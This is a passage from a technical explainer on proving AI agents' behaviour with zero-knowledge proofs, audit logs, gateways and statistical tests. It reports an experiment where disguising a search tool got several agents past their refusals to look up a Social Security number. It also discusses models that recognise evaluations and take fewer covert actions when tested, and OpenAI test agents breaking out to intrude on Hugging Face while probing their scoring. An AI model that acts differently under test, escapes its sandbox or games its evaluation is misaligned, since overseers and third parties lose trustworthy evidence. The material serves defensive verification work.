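To use sumcheck, the hospital labels the four positions 00, 01, 10 and 11. It then replaces the first digit with a variable t and draws a straight line from the value at 0 to the value at 1. The weights at positions 00 and 10 are 1 and 3, so their line is 1 + 2t. The weights at 01 and 11 give 2 + 2t. The inputs give 1 + t and 3t in the same way.

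1. The hospital multiplies each line of weights by the matching line of inputs and adds the results: q₁(t) = (1 + 2t)(1 + t) + (2 + 2t)(3t) = 1 + 9t + 8t². It sends this formula to the wholesaler.
2. The wholesaler checks that q₁(0) + q₁(1) = 1 + 18 = 19. It then picks a random value for t, say 3, and calculates q₁(3) = 100.
3. At t = 3, the four weights have shrunk to two, 7 and 8, and the inputs to 4 and 9. The hospital now has to prove that 7·4 + 8·9 = 100. It does the same with the second digit and sends q₂(t) = (7 + t)(4 + 5t) = 28 + 39t + 5t².
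4. The wholesaler checks that q₂(0) + q₂(1) = 28 + 72 = 100, picks t = 2 and calculates q₂(2) = 126.
5. Only one weight and one input remain, 9 and 14. The hospital opens its commitments at this point to show that these values are correct, and the wholesaler checks that 9·14 = 126.

Suppose the hospital claims 20 instead. It could send 1 + 10t + 8t², which passes the check in step 2 because 1 + 19 = 20. But at t = 3 this formula gives 103, while the true sum is 100. The hospital would have to lie again in the next round, and the opened values would then almost certainly not match. Two different quadratic formulas agree for at most two values of t, so in each round at most two of the roughly 2¹²⁴ challenges Sable can pick would hide the lie.

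With four products, the wholesaler saves no work. But every round halves the length of the sum, so 4,096 products take 12 rounds and a million take 20. For a whole matrix product, the wholesaler first combines all entries of the result with random factors, which leaves a single sum to check. Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes about 69 billion multiplications, but the sumcheck takes only 12 rounds. The hospital saves no work, because it has to go through all the data to produce the formulas, so creating a proof takes much more computation than checking it.

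The 9 in step 5 combines the secret weights: 2·1 − 4·2 − 3·3 + 6·4 = 9. Four such equations would usually be enough to calculate all four weights, so a zero-knowledge system disguises the opened values with random numbers. Sable does not disguise them, and Solberg estimates that proofs of this kind would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 uses.

A complete proof works backwards through the model. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) explains that the prover and verifier start with a claim about the output, reduce it to a claim about the layer before, and repeat this until they reach the input. The wholesaler knows the input, which is the order, so it can check the last claim itself.

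### Lookup tables for everything else

Sumcheck can't directly handle functions that use exponentials, such as softmax, so the two sides agree on a table that lists the correct output for every permitted input. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) uses tables with 65,536 entries. For GELU, a function that many language models apply inside each layer, the average error from the table was 0.026%.

The hospital then has to prove that every pair of input and output it used is in the table. Suppose the table contains the pairs A, B and C, each written as one number, and the model used A twice and C once. The hospital commits to the counts 2, 0 and 1. The wholesaler picks a random number α and checks that

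1/(α−A) + 1/(α−A) + 1/(α−C) = 2/(α−A) + 0/(α−B) + 1/(α−C).

If the hospital had used a false pair D, the left side would also contain 1/(α−D), and no choice of counts could make the two sides equal except by chance. With billions of lookups, the verifier can use the sumcheck protocol to check the sums without adding every term itself.

This method, called LogUp, has a weakness when the number of lookups is larger than the prime p. Someone who used D exactly p times would add p/(α−D) to the left side, which is zero modulo p. The 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B needs about 700 billion lookups to process 16,384 tokens (words or parts of words). Sable therefore splits the lookups into batches smaller than its prime.

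### What the proofs cost

Published times are hard to compare because some systems prove one pass over a text, some prove every token of a reply, and some have proved only parts of a model. The table includes zkLLM, an early system for large models, and a later run of it by Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*. The zkPyTorch figure comes from noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, and the FlashProve figure comes from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

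| System and date | Model | What the time covers | Time to create | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion parameters | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 803 s on one GPU | Xia and colleagues |
| zkLLM, run again in 2026 | Llama-2-7B | One inference | 388 s on one GPU | Anchuri and colleagues |
| zkPyTorch, 2025 | Llama-3 8B | One token | 150 s on one processor core | noze |
| zkGPT, run again in 2026 | GPT-2 | 64 tokens | 147.7 s on 192 cores | Sanjaya and colleagues |
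| zkComposer, 2026 | GPT-2 | A full pass, in pieces | Up to 6.84 times faster than zkGPT | Sanjaya and colleagues |
| NanoZK, 2026 | GPT-2 Small | All 12 layers, projected from smaller parts | About 14 minutes | Wang |
| Attestable, August 2026 | Gemma 4 31B | Inference, as the company describes it | 53 tokens per second on one GPU | Xia and colleagues |
| FlashProve, November 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Passes over 1,024 tokens | 110 tokens per second on one GPU | Help Net Security |
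| Sable, November 2026 | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens, including every token of the reply | 92.5 s on one GPU | Solberg |

At zkPyTorch's 150 seconds per token, a 2,000-token answer would take about three and a half days to prove. This estimate is extrapolated from a single core, and a larger machine would be faster. The preprint that reports the per-token time has not been peer reviewed and describes no experimental setup, according to noze. Sable proves twice as many tokens, from a model four times the size, in a minute and a half, but it uses a fast GPU and does not hide the weights.

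Attestable's figure is the company's own claim, and Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) notes that the company hasn't published its code. The same article gives a better idea of recent progress because it compares FlashProve with the earlier VerInf on the same model, Llama 4 Maverick. VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens.

FlashProve's speed of 110 tokens per second refers to the text the model reads. At this speed, a text of 1,024 tokens uses about nine seconds of GPU time. The speed was measured on batches of 24 texts, so a whole batch of that length would take nearly four minutes. According to Solberg, each proof by default checks only one token of output, the model's top choice for the next token. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard.

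Proofs also take time to check, and some are large. The zkLLM paper reports a proof of only 183 kilobytes for Llama-2-7B, which took 2.36 seconds to check in Anchuri and colleagues' run. A FlashProve proof is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads. A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens is 135 mebibytes and takes 19 seconds to check on one core. These sizes are manageable for an order but awkward for a chat message.

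Sanjaya and colleagues found that zkGPT took about 1,560 times as long to prove a result as GPT-2 took to produce it. Adding processor cores beyond 16 hardly helped, because the cores were waiting for data from memory. zkComposer divides the model into groups of layers and proves each group separately. The proofs for neighbouring groups use the same commitment to the numbers passed between those groups, so the prover can't change the numbers. Different cores can then work on different groups, or a machine with little memory can prove the groups one at a time.

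Part of the proving time hardly depends on the length of the text. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), increasing the text from 4 to 32 tokens multiplied the proving time by only 1.8. Proving one long text therefore takes much less time than proving many short ones.

### Checking random paths instead

Anchuri and colleagues propose a much cheaper test that doesn't prove every step. It relies on the trace, which is the list of every number that the model's neurons produce during a run. If a provider hosts the approval model, the test works like this:

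1. The model's developer publishes a commitment to the weights.
2. The provider runs the model, commits to the whole trace and sends the wholesaler the answer and the commitment.
3. The wholesaler sends a random challenge. It selects one output neuron, then one of the neurons that feed into it, and so on back to the input.
4. The provider opens the weights and the parts of the trace needed to check this path.
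5. The wholesaler recalculates each neuron on the path and compares the results.

The researchers first considered checking neurons at random, without following a path. But two related models often differ very little in their early layers, so many of these checks would pass for the wrong model. A path always includes the later layers, where the differences are larger, and it ends at an input that the provider can't change.

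For Llama-2-7B, the provider took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the trace, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof on the same machine. The check took about 12 milliseconds. The method isn't zero-knowledge, because the proof, which is around 3.4 megabytes, reveals some of the model's weights and neuron values. It therefore suits open-weight models better than a model the hospital wants to keep secret.

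The test is fast, but its guarantee is weaker. It is meant to detect a provider that runs a clearly different model and submits that model's genuine trace. The evidence that it does so is experimental. In one experiment, it distinguished Llama-2-7B from its chat version on 25 texts. None of the researchers' forged traces passed in about 3.5 million path checks, but a cleverer forger might still succeed. A lightly quantized copy of the promised model would presumably be harder to detect than a differently trained one, because its numbers are closer to the original's.

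If a provider changes just one neuron in a layer of N neurons, a path has at most a 1 in N chance of including it. With 4,096 neurons, the wholesaler would need about 2,800 paths for an even chance of finding the change. Anchuri and colleagues argue that models with only two possible answers are safer, because a cheating provider can only replace one answer with the other. This seems too optimistic when the answers are "approve" and "refuse", since changing one neuron might be enough to change the answer. The method is better at catching a provider that regularly substitutes a cheaper model than at protecting a particular order.

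The paper also describes a version with two providers, at least one of which must be honest. If their answers differ, they find the first step where their traces disagree by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. This takes about 20 rounds for a million steps, and the wholesaler then has to check only that step itself.

As a compromise between these methods, a provider can give full proofs of a few randomly chosen layers. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) tests this on models from GPT-2 to Llama-2-70B, although the result for the largest model comes from a single run. But if a provider falsified one layer of an 80-layer model and the wholesaler checked eight, the wholesaler would miss the falsified layer nine times out of ten.

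### Proving a test score

An auditor may care more about how well the approval model works in general than about one answer. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, describe a way to prove a model's test score without revealing its weights:

1. The auditor chooses how to score the model, for example by the share of forbidden orders it refuses.
2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor reveals the test questions.
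4. The developer runs the model on them and proves that the score is correct.

The order matters because a developer who knew the questions in advance could train the model to answer them. The auditor also needs new questions for the next version, since the developer has seen the old ones.

Liang and colleagues measured 131 seconds of proving time for a 13-billion-parameter model on a text of 512 tokens, and 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters. These times cover only the model's main operations. At 131 seconds per order, proving a test of 500 orders would take about 18 hours, and proving the full computation would take somewhat longer. That is reasonable for a test that the developer runs once per version. The score applies only to the auditor's 500 orders, so its usefulness depends on how well they represent the orders the model will process.

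### Proving a training step

zkLLMPoT's name refers to a proof of training, but its proof covers the finished model's score and says nothing about how the developer trained it. Other systems prove the training steps themselves. The developer commits to the training data and the starting weights, then proves that each change to the weights followed from them. A hospital could use this to show that its developer had adapted the approval model with the agreed examples and no others.

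The existing systems mostly use LoRA, which leaves the model's original weights fixed and trains a small number of additional ones. Xia and colleagues report that VeriLoRA, which handles models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove each training step. That is about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving a run of 1,000 steps would take 34 to 69 hours. VFT, a newer system, has a reported proving time of 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four GPUs, and can combine the proofs of all the steps into one certificate.

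This makes it possible to prove a short fine-tuning run, though doing so takes a lot of computation. Training a large model from scratch takes far more computation and changes all its weights, and Liang and colleagues consider it impractical to prove every step with current techniques. A proof of training also can't show that the data were good. If the agreed examples taught the model to approve overpriced gloves, the proof would still be valid.

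### Proving that a model approved an action

For the €12,000 order, the hospital needs proof of only one verdict. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* describes a similar use, in which a company proves that a particular model approved its business plan. FlashProve's default setting would work well here, because a verdict can be a single token. The proof would show that the committed model ranked "approve" highest given the order.

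The order and the rules would have to fit into 1,024 tokens, which is perhaps 750 words. A short list of rules would fit, but not a purchasing manual.

The prompt can also expose private data. According to Infobae, anyone checking a FlashProve proof needs the question as well as the answer, so if the hospital included its €50,000 limit in the prompt, the wholesaler would see it. The hospital could instead train its rules into the weights, which stay secret, or prove the limit separately with a range proof. NanoZK's design also allows a secret input, but then the proof must establish that the input contains this particular order. Otherwise the hospital could get approval for a box of pencils and attach the proof to an order for gloves.

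Using a small model doesn't necessarily make the proof fast. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, a proof for GPT-2 on a text of 16 tokens, run with 32 processor threads, took 104 seconds for the small version and 526 seconds for the large one. FlashProve needs less GPU time than that for a text 64 times as long, from a model with hundreds of times as many parameters. The choice of proof system and hardware can affect proving time more than the size of the model does.

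A proof of approval is affordable for an order like this. Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 US cents, and a delay of a few minutes is harmless if the goods leave the next morning. Proving the purchasing agent's entire search for gloves would be much harder, because the agent might read dozens of web pages and compare several suppliers, which is far more text than FlashProve can handle. It is more practical to use a small approval model to check the final order and prove only that check.

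Providers with millions of users would struggle to prove every reply, because few customers would pay for the extra GPU time. Help Net Security reports that FlashProve's proofs required about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference, and about 94 times at the heaviest load. In *Optimistic TEE-Rollups*, Chan and colleagues propose proving a random sample instead. Using the lower figure, proving one reply in 100 would add about 72% to total GPU time, and proving one in 1,000 would add about 7%.

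If a provider has to prove one in every 100 replies and substitutes a cheaper model 100 times, it has a 63% chance of getting caught, since 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63. The provider must commit to its replies before it learns which ones it has to prove. Sampling can discourage systematic cheating, but if the wholesaler needs certainty about one expensive order, the hospital has to prove that order.

### What the wholesaler learns from a valid proof

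A valid proof shows that the committed model gave this output for this input. The wholesaler still needs a reason to trust that model, because the hospital could commit to a tiny model that approves everything. The auditor can provide that reason by examining the model and putting its commitment in a signed credential. If the model is open-weight, anyone can calculate a commitment from the published weights and check that it matches Sable's.

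The wholesaler also can't tell how many times the hospital ran the model. Many language models choose their words partly at random. If a model approves a bad order once in 20 attempts, a hospital that tries 20 times has a 64% chance of at least one approval, and it can present only the proof of that approval. Sable prevents this by deriving the random choices from a number that the client supplies, and the wholesaler could be the one to supply it. FlashProve requires the model to choose its words without randomness. With either method, the hospital could still reword the order until the model approved it, though a fixed order form would leave less room for this.

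The proof software may contain errors, as Bulletproofs did. FlashProve's designers verified their protocol's security with Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs. According to Help Net Security, they don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code match, so somebody has to compare them by hand. They also warn that the time needed to create a proof might reveal something about the model's weights, Infobae reports.

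Finally, the proof applies to the rounded model, which may answer differently from the one a provider normally runs. Solberg compared Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B with the original on Wikipedia text and found that they chose different next tokens at 13.7% of positions. For FlashProve, the figure was 6.8% on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. A single different token can change the rest of a reply, so a provider can't expect to generate a long answer with the original model and prove it afterwards with the rounded one.

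The provider could serve the rounded model to its customers, with some loss of quality. On two Qwen3 models, the rounded versions scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, and within 1.7 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) claims to prove replies from models that run in their usual number formats, which would remove the problem. But this is a preprint by one independent researcher, part of its zero-knowledge argument is still unresolved, and a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time.

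The hospital can avoid the mismatch by treating the rounded model's verdict as its official approval. The auditor then has to test the rounded model, because it may approve an order that the original would have refused.

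## Why proof of behaviour is harder than proof of identity

A proof that the approval model answered "approve" covers one completed computation. A wholesaler that expects to deal with the hospital's agent for years would also like to know, for example, whether the agent keeps to its purchasing rules. A claim that it does is a behavioural claim, which concerns what an agent did or will do rather than what it is or is allowed to do.

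Every zero-knowledge proof has the same form. The two sides agree in advance on a relation R, which is a test that a computer can run on public data x and secret data w. The proof shows that the prover has some w for which R(x, w) is true. Some claims fit this form much better than others:

- "This order was within the limit." Here x is the price of €12,000 and the hospital's signed commitment, and w is the limit and the random number inside the commitment. R checks that w matches the commitment and that the limit is at least €12,000.
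- "The agent will never overspend." This covers every input the agent might receive, including web pages that nobody has written yet. If a model distinguishes 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, so nobody can run the test on all of them.
- "The agent acts in the hospital's interest." Nobody has written down an R for this. Two purchasing managers with all the records in front of them could disagree about whether to pay 10% more for gloves that arrive tomorrow.

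Identity claims are easy to put in the form a proof requires, because everyone already agrees on how to check a signature. But a credential that verifies what an agent is can't guarantee how it will behave, as Otsuka and colleagues point out.

Some claims about all future inputs can be proved. A few lines of ordinary code that reject every order above €50,000 will do so whatever the language model outputs, and an auditor can confirm this by reading them. Engineers mostly handle the problem this way, replacing a claim about the model with one about something simpler that surrounds it.

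### Rules that need judgement

There is no agreed test for whether an agent has followed a rule such as "buy nothing extravagant". *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives the similar example of a policy that an agent "discloses no identifying information", and treats such rules as impossible to verify, even for an auditor who has every record.

The best reply is to agree on a judge and prove that the judge approved the order. The judge can be a person who signs the decision, or a committed model whose output the hospital proves with zkML. "This judge approved this order" is a relation fixed in advance, so proving it is no longer the difficulty.

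The wholesaler then has to rely on the judge's decisions. Suppose the judge approves one in every 100 bad orders. If the purchasing agent makes bad orders by accident, the judge will stop nearly all of them. But an agent that has learned which bad orders get through, perhaps because its training rewarded approvals, can submit only those. A low error rate on ordinary orders is therefore weak evidence that the judge will stop bad orders from an agent that adapts to it.

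### When the judge needs to see private data

Suppose the wholesaler supplies a scarce antibiotic only to hospitals whose patients need it. A pharmacist can judge the need from patients' records, but the wholesaler must not see them. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) examines this kind of problem. Its example is an employer who needs to know whether a worker is fit to work at heights, which depends on a physician's reading of confidential medical records.

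They model the judge as an oracle, a function f that both sides can query but whose inner workings neither can use. The oracle might be a person's judgement, a laboratory test or the web. A public procedure D takes the claim x and the private data w, queries the oracle, and accepts or rejects. The hospital must convince the wholesaler that it has some w for which D accepts, and the wholesaler may spend much longer on its check than D takes to run.

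Their first theorem is that some procedures of this kind have no zero-knowledge proof, nor even a proof that meets a weaker goal called witness hiding. A witness-hiding proof lets the wholesaler learn something about the private data, but not enough to reconstruct all of it or find other data that would pass.

The argument uses a table of random bits. In a small version, the table has three columns and eight rows, and each row has a three-bit label. The hospital claims that some row contains only zeros, and its secret is that row's label. Either side can ask the oracle for any entry, but must name the row. In the full version, the table has m columns and 2ᵐ rows, which is too many to search when m is large.

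1. Each row has a 1 in 8 chance of being all zeros, so the chance that no row is all zeros is (7/8)⁸, or about 34%. For large tables it is about 37%.
2. Suppose no row is all zeros, which makes the hospital's claim false. A dishonest hospital picks a row at random, say 101, and runs the honest proving software. Whenever the software asks about row 101, the hospital feeds it zeros.
3. The software now sends the same messages as it would if row 101 really were all zeros. In that case the claim would be true and the wholesaler would have to accept it.
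4. The wholesaler has to tell these two situations apart, although the messages are identical. The tables differ only in row 101, so the wholesaler has to look there.
5. To look there, it needs the label 101. A reliable check of an honest claim therefore gives the hospital's secret away.

Adding a second AI system doesn't help. In debate, one of the main proposals for checking AI systems' work, two systems argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge. If both have the private data, a dishonest one can reveal it. If only one has the data, the opponent and the judge together can do no more than a single verifier, so the first theorem still applies.

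The second theorem, however, shows that every procedure of this kind has a zero-knowledge proof if the oracle signs each answer together with its question, provided that secure hash functions exist. In the antibiotic example, the pharmacist would examine the records and sign each question and answer. The hospital would keep the records and signed answers private, and prove that it has records and validly signed answers that lead D to accept. The wholesaler could check the proof quickly without questioning the pharmacist.

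This arrangement moves the trust to the pharmacist, who sees the records and has to keep them private, sign only genuine answers and protect the signing key. If the pharmacist makes a mistake or takes a bribe, the hospital can produce a valid proof of a wrong judgement. Both theorems also concern a single conclusion drawn from given data, so they don't cover what the agent will do in the future or what it left out of its records.

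The impossibility result is narrower than the paper's title may suggest. Its proof uses an oracle with random answers to show that no method works for every procedure, but a particular check by a particular judge may still have a private proof. The result also doesn't apply when the judge is a committed model, because zkML can prove the model's calculation as part of an ordinary computation. When the judge is a human or a laboratory, the practical solution is for them to sign their answers.

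### Turning a written policy into automatic checks

Another way to deal with judgement is to exercise it in advance, by translating a written policy into fixed rules. Zheng, Chen and Hu (2025), in *AUDAGENT*, describe a tool that does this for privacy policies and then watches an agent while it works:

1. Four language models read the policy separately. For each type of data, they extract how the agent may collect it, for what purpose, who may receive it and how long the agent may keep it. The tool keeps the data types that at least three models found.
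2. While the agent runs, the tool captures its web traffic. A detector on the user's own machine looks for personal data such as names and email addresses.
3. The tool follows each type of data through a small state machine. An email address may move from "collected" to "used" to "disclosed" if the policy allows each step. If the agent sends the address to a recipient that the policy doesn't allow, no step fits and the tool reports a violation.
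4. The tool displays the violation in a web browser. It can also block the message.

The vote is meant to catch misreadings. If each model is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, and three of the four find a rule, there is a 94% chance that the policy contains it (1/(1 + (0.2/0.8)²)). Models trained on similar text probably make similar mistakes, so the real figure is likely to be lower. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that independence is an idealisation.

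The translation also loses some of the meaning. The tool classifies every purpose as "relevant" or "irrelevant", and counts data as relevant if it appears later in the task, for example in a tool call. If an agent needlessly put a patient's name into a glove order, the tool would count that use as relevant, and only the rule about recipients could flag it.

One experiment showed why such checks are useful. Researchers asked agents built on models from four companies to look up a US Social Security number with a web search tool, and all four refused. When the researchers disguised the search tool as a tool for saving files, the Claude and Gemini agents went ahead, the DeepSeek agent warned the user and asked for confirmation, and only the GPT-4o agent refused. Newer models may do better, but a fixed rule against disclosing these numbers doesn't depend on whether the model recognizes the disguised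 tool.

The fixed rule depends on the detector. On two sets of 100 texts, the detector found 75% and 52% of the personal data, while 14% and 36% of the items it flagged were wrong. Zheng and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a run that passes their checks contains no violation. But the checks can't catch data the detector misses, so a run without alarms is weak evidence of compliance. Speed is less of a problem, since the checks added only 0.12 to 0.51 seconds to a task, apart from a start-up delay of about 3.7 seconds.

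The tool protects users from their own agents. Before the wholesaler could rely on it, the hospital would have to show that it ran the tool and that all of the agent's traffic passed through it.

### What a log can prove

Claims about past conduct are easier to check than claims about the future, because the actions have already happened and may have left records. According to Zhao and colleagues, an auditor can check such a claim only if it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for deciding whether the agent complied. An auditor therefore can't check a claim like "our agent is safe", which specifies none of these.

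Zhao and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. The narrower claim that can be checked is that, in March, every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm fell within a permission a person had already granted for that recipient and file. Three separate systems write the records: the agent keeps its own log, an authorisation server records permissions, and the mail gateway records deliveries.

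| Email | What the records contain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | The agent's log names a permission. The server recorded a person's approval for the same recipient and file, and the gateway delivered that file four seconds later | Complied |
| tx-23 | The agent's log has a confirmation from its own chat window, but the server's complete log has no matching permission | Violated the policy |
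| tx-31 | The agent's log names no permission, and the server has lost its records for that hour | Undecidable |

The violation in tx-23 alone refutes the claim about March. To support the claim, the firm would have to account for every email and show that none was missing from the records. Good conduct is therefore much harder to prove than bad conduct. Even showing that tx-23 was a violation requires a complete server log, because an incomplete one might be missing a permission that the server had recorded.

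Many systems protect their logs with a hash chain, as the Proof Gateway does. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for authorising agents' actions, the hash of row i is

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ i ‖ detailsᵢ),

where detailsᵢ describes one decision, so an edited row no longer fits the chain. The hospital can still erase private details when it no longer needs them, because the chain covers hashes of the details and not the encrypted originals.

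Someone who controls the whole log can alter an old row and recalculate every later hash. To make this detectable, the hospital must regularly give the latest hash to an outsider, who can later compare it with the log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that a tamper-evident log inside the operator's own systems doesn't remove the need to trust the operator. According to *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), existing agent-monitoring platforms assume that the operator cooperates.

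An outsider with the latest hash still can't detect that an entry was never written. If the agent places five orders and logs only four, the log contains rows 1 to 4 and an unbroken chain. Zhao and colleagues therefore separate completeness from integrity, and ask auditors to check the log against an independent record that every relevant action must reach, and that record against the log. The hospital's bank payments are a broader record than one wholesaler's invoices because they cover all suppliers. An October payment with no matching log entry would reveal a gap, but the auditor would miss payments from an account they didn't know about.

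### Forcing every action through one gateway

The best way to prevent missing records is to make it impossible to act without creating one. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a system that carries out each action only after recording it, and concludes that every executed action has evidence. That is true of actions that pass through the system, but an agent with another route to the outside world can still act without leaving a record.

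Gopalakrishna states this condition for his Proof Gateway, which has to be the only path to the protected action because a proof can't constrain an agent that can reach the same service another way. He also considers spreading the checks over several machines, each of which would have to send a signed receipt to a shared log. Otherwise, a hijacked machine could check a request, act on it and record nothing.

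The hospital could meet the condition by giving the gateway, and not the agent, its payment keys and the passwords to its supplier accounts. An outsider can't easily confirm that it has done so. Remote attestation can show which program the gateway runs, but it can't show whether someone at the hospital has set up a second account on a laptop. Suppliers could mostly solve this problem themselves by accepting only orders signed with the gateway's key.

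A gateway also has to keep up with its workload. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) notes that research on audit logs has concentrated on preventing changes, and instead examines whether a log stays complete and fast under a real load. If the hospital's gateway falls behind, it should hold orders until it can record them, because letting any through unrecorded would defeat its purpose.

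### Auditing records without reading them

The hospital may not want to show an auditor its dealings with other suppliers. Jing and Qi (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Audit for Internet of Agents*, describe a system in which agents communicate over MCP and send proofs about their messages to an independent audit service. An agent can prove how many tokens it used, so that a customer can check a bill, or prove that an output is authentic without revealing the input. The service can also check the format and general type of messages. Jing and Qi report that verification adds less than 4.14% overhead to communication.

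These proofs are better suited to billing than to checking conduct, because a correctly formatted message of the right type can still contain a terrible order. But the same approach could cover any purchasing rule that can be checked with arithmetic. For example, the bank could sign a commitment to the amount of each payment, and the hospital could then prove that all 300 payments in October were below €50,000. At the speed Gopalakrishna measured for range proofs, 300 separate proofs would take about two seconds to create and 182 kilobytes to store. The auditor would learn that those 300 payments followed the rule without seeing any amount, but the proofs would not cover payments made from another bank.

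### The same weights under different instructions

Records of an agent's October orders help predict its November orders only if it keeps behaving the same way. Identical weights don't ensure this, because the same model can act differently under another system prompt or after reading an injected instruction, and its output is partly random.

The hospital can attest the agent's configuration, which rules out a secret change of prompt or model, and restrict its permissions, which limits the damage an injected instruction can cause. *Bounded Agents* tested such restrictions on 609 pairs of a task and an injected attack, assuming the model itself was compromised. The restrictions stopped every attempt to steal data and reduced the number of successful attacks that destroyed or manipulated data. On other benchmarks, they didn't stop attacks that needed only one harmful action within the agent's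 permissions, such as an order for overpriced gloves.

Restrictions do support one useful claim about the future. If the hospital's payment system blocks payments above €60,000 a month for the agent's orders, the hospital can show that the agent can't spend more than that, whatever it reads. It still can't prove that the agent will buy sensibly within that limit.

### What 3,000 successful tests show

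When no fixed rule captures the conduct in question, an auditor has to rely on statistical evidence. Suppose the auditor gives the purchasing agent 3,000 independent test orders and finds no violations. If the agent's violation rate per order is p, its chance of passing all the tests is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.001, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is at most about 0.1%.

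A rate of 0.1% would still mean about 100 violations in 100,000 orders. The upper bound after n tests without a violation is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 such tests. If the auditor had found one violation in the 3,000 tests, the bound would have been about 0.16%.

The calculation assumes the tests are independent. If the auditor wrote 30 scenarios and made 100 small variations of each, the agent might pass or fail all the variations of a scenario together. The 3,000 tests would then count as only about 30 independent tests, and the bound would be 9.5%.

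The tests also have to resemble real use. An auditor in October can't include a supplier that opens in December, and random tests reveal little about how the agent will handle an opponent who is looking for weaknesses. An unusual sentence that makes the agent overpay might never appear in 3,000 tests, but a dishonest supplier that discovers it can put it in every quotation.

Short-lived credentials and repeated audits reduce these problems. If the agent places 100,000 orders a year, a one-month credential covers about 8,300 of them, and a violation rate of 0.1% would mean about eight violations before the next audit. The auditor can also add new suppliers and newly discovered attacks to each audit. These measures limit how long the wholesaler relies on an outdated result, but they don't make the agent behave better.

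### Agents that recognise a test

Statistical evidence is much weaker if the agent behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to distinguish test transcripts from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. There is evidence that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found that models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being tested.

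If the purchasing agent recognises 90% of the auditor's tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 300 tests provide evidence about its ordinary conduct, and the bound rises from 0.1% to about 1%. An agent that recognised every test could pass any number of them regardless of how it behaved in real use.

More realistic tests help, but the auditor can't be sure that they are realistic enough. A better approach is to examine a random sample of the agent's real orders, chosen only after the agent has acted. The agent then has no test to recognise, and the orders are typical of its use in that period. An agent that expects audits may still be careful all the time, which would benefit the wholesaler. This method requires a complete log, because the auditor can't sample unrecorded orders, and it finds violations only after the damage is done.

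### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion several days before the public learned who was responsible, and OpenAI only found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, a research organisation that later investigated, reported that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored.

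Credentials might have sped up the attribution. If the agents' requests had included a signature that led back to OpenAI, Hugging Face would have known whom to call. But an agent that acts outside its permissions doesn't need to present a credential. It can break in with a stolen password or a software flaw, and neither requires it to identify itself.

Hugging Face could refuse every request that lacks a credential, but this would turn away ordinary visitors and wouldn't stop an attacker who bypassed the check. Credentials help honest agents prove that they have permission, but they don't show that an operator's agents are doing nothing else, which is what Hugging Face would have needed to know.

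The claim that test agents stay inside their test environment is about behaviour, and the best support for it is a barrier that controls all their connections to the outside. The barrier in this case failed. A separate record of every outgoing connection, which the agents could neither avoid nor alter, could have given OpenAI evidence of the intrusion without the agents' cooperation.

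## Who vouches for the claims, and who accepts them

Many of the checks in the earlier sections end with a signature that the wholesaler has to trust. Suppose an auditor runs 30 test orders, skips the source code, and signs a credential stating that the purchasing agent follows its rules. The wholesaler's software will accept the credential despite the careless audit, because a valid signature proves only that the auditor signed the credential.

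The credential could state how many tests the auditor ran and include a hash of the full report. The wholesaler would then see that 30 tests without a violation are still consistent with a violation rate of almost 10%. But a dishonest auditor can write 3,000 instead of 30, so the wholesaler also needs a reason to believe the auditor.

### What each issuer knows and gains

| Issuer | What it knows first-hand | What it gains by vouching | Claims it is best placed to sign |
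|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | What it authorised and what it installed | Better terms from suppliers | Who is responsible, and what the agent may do |
| Developer | How it built and tested the software | Sales | The hash of each release |
| Auditor | What it examined, on the day it looked | A fee, often from the company it examines | Test results and approved versions |
| Cloud provider | Who rents a machine and where the machine is | Rent | The location and custody of the hardware |
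| State | Which organisations exist and who represents them | Little from any single order | Legal identity |

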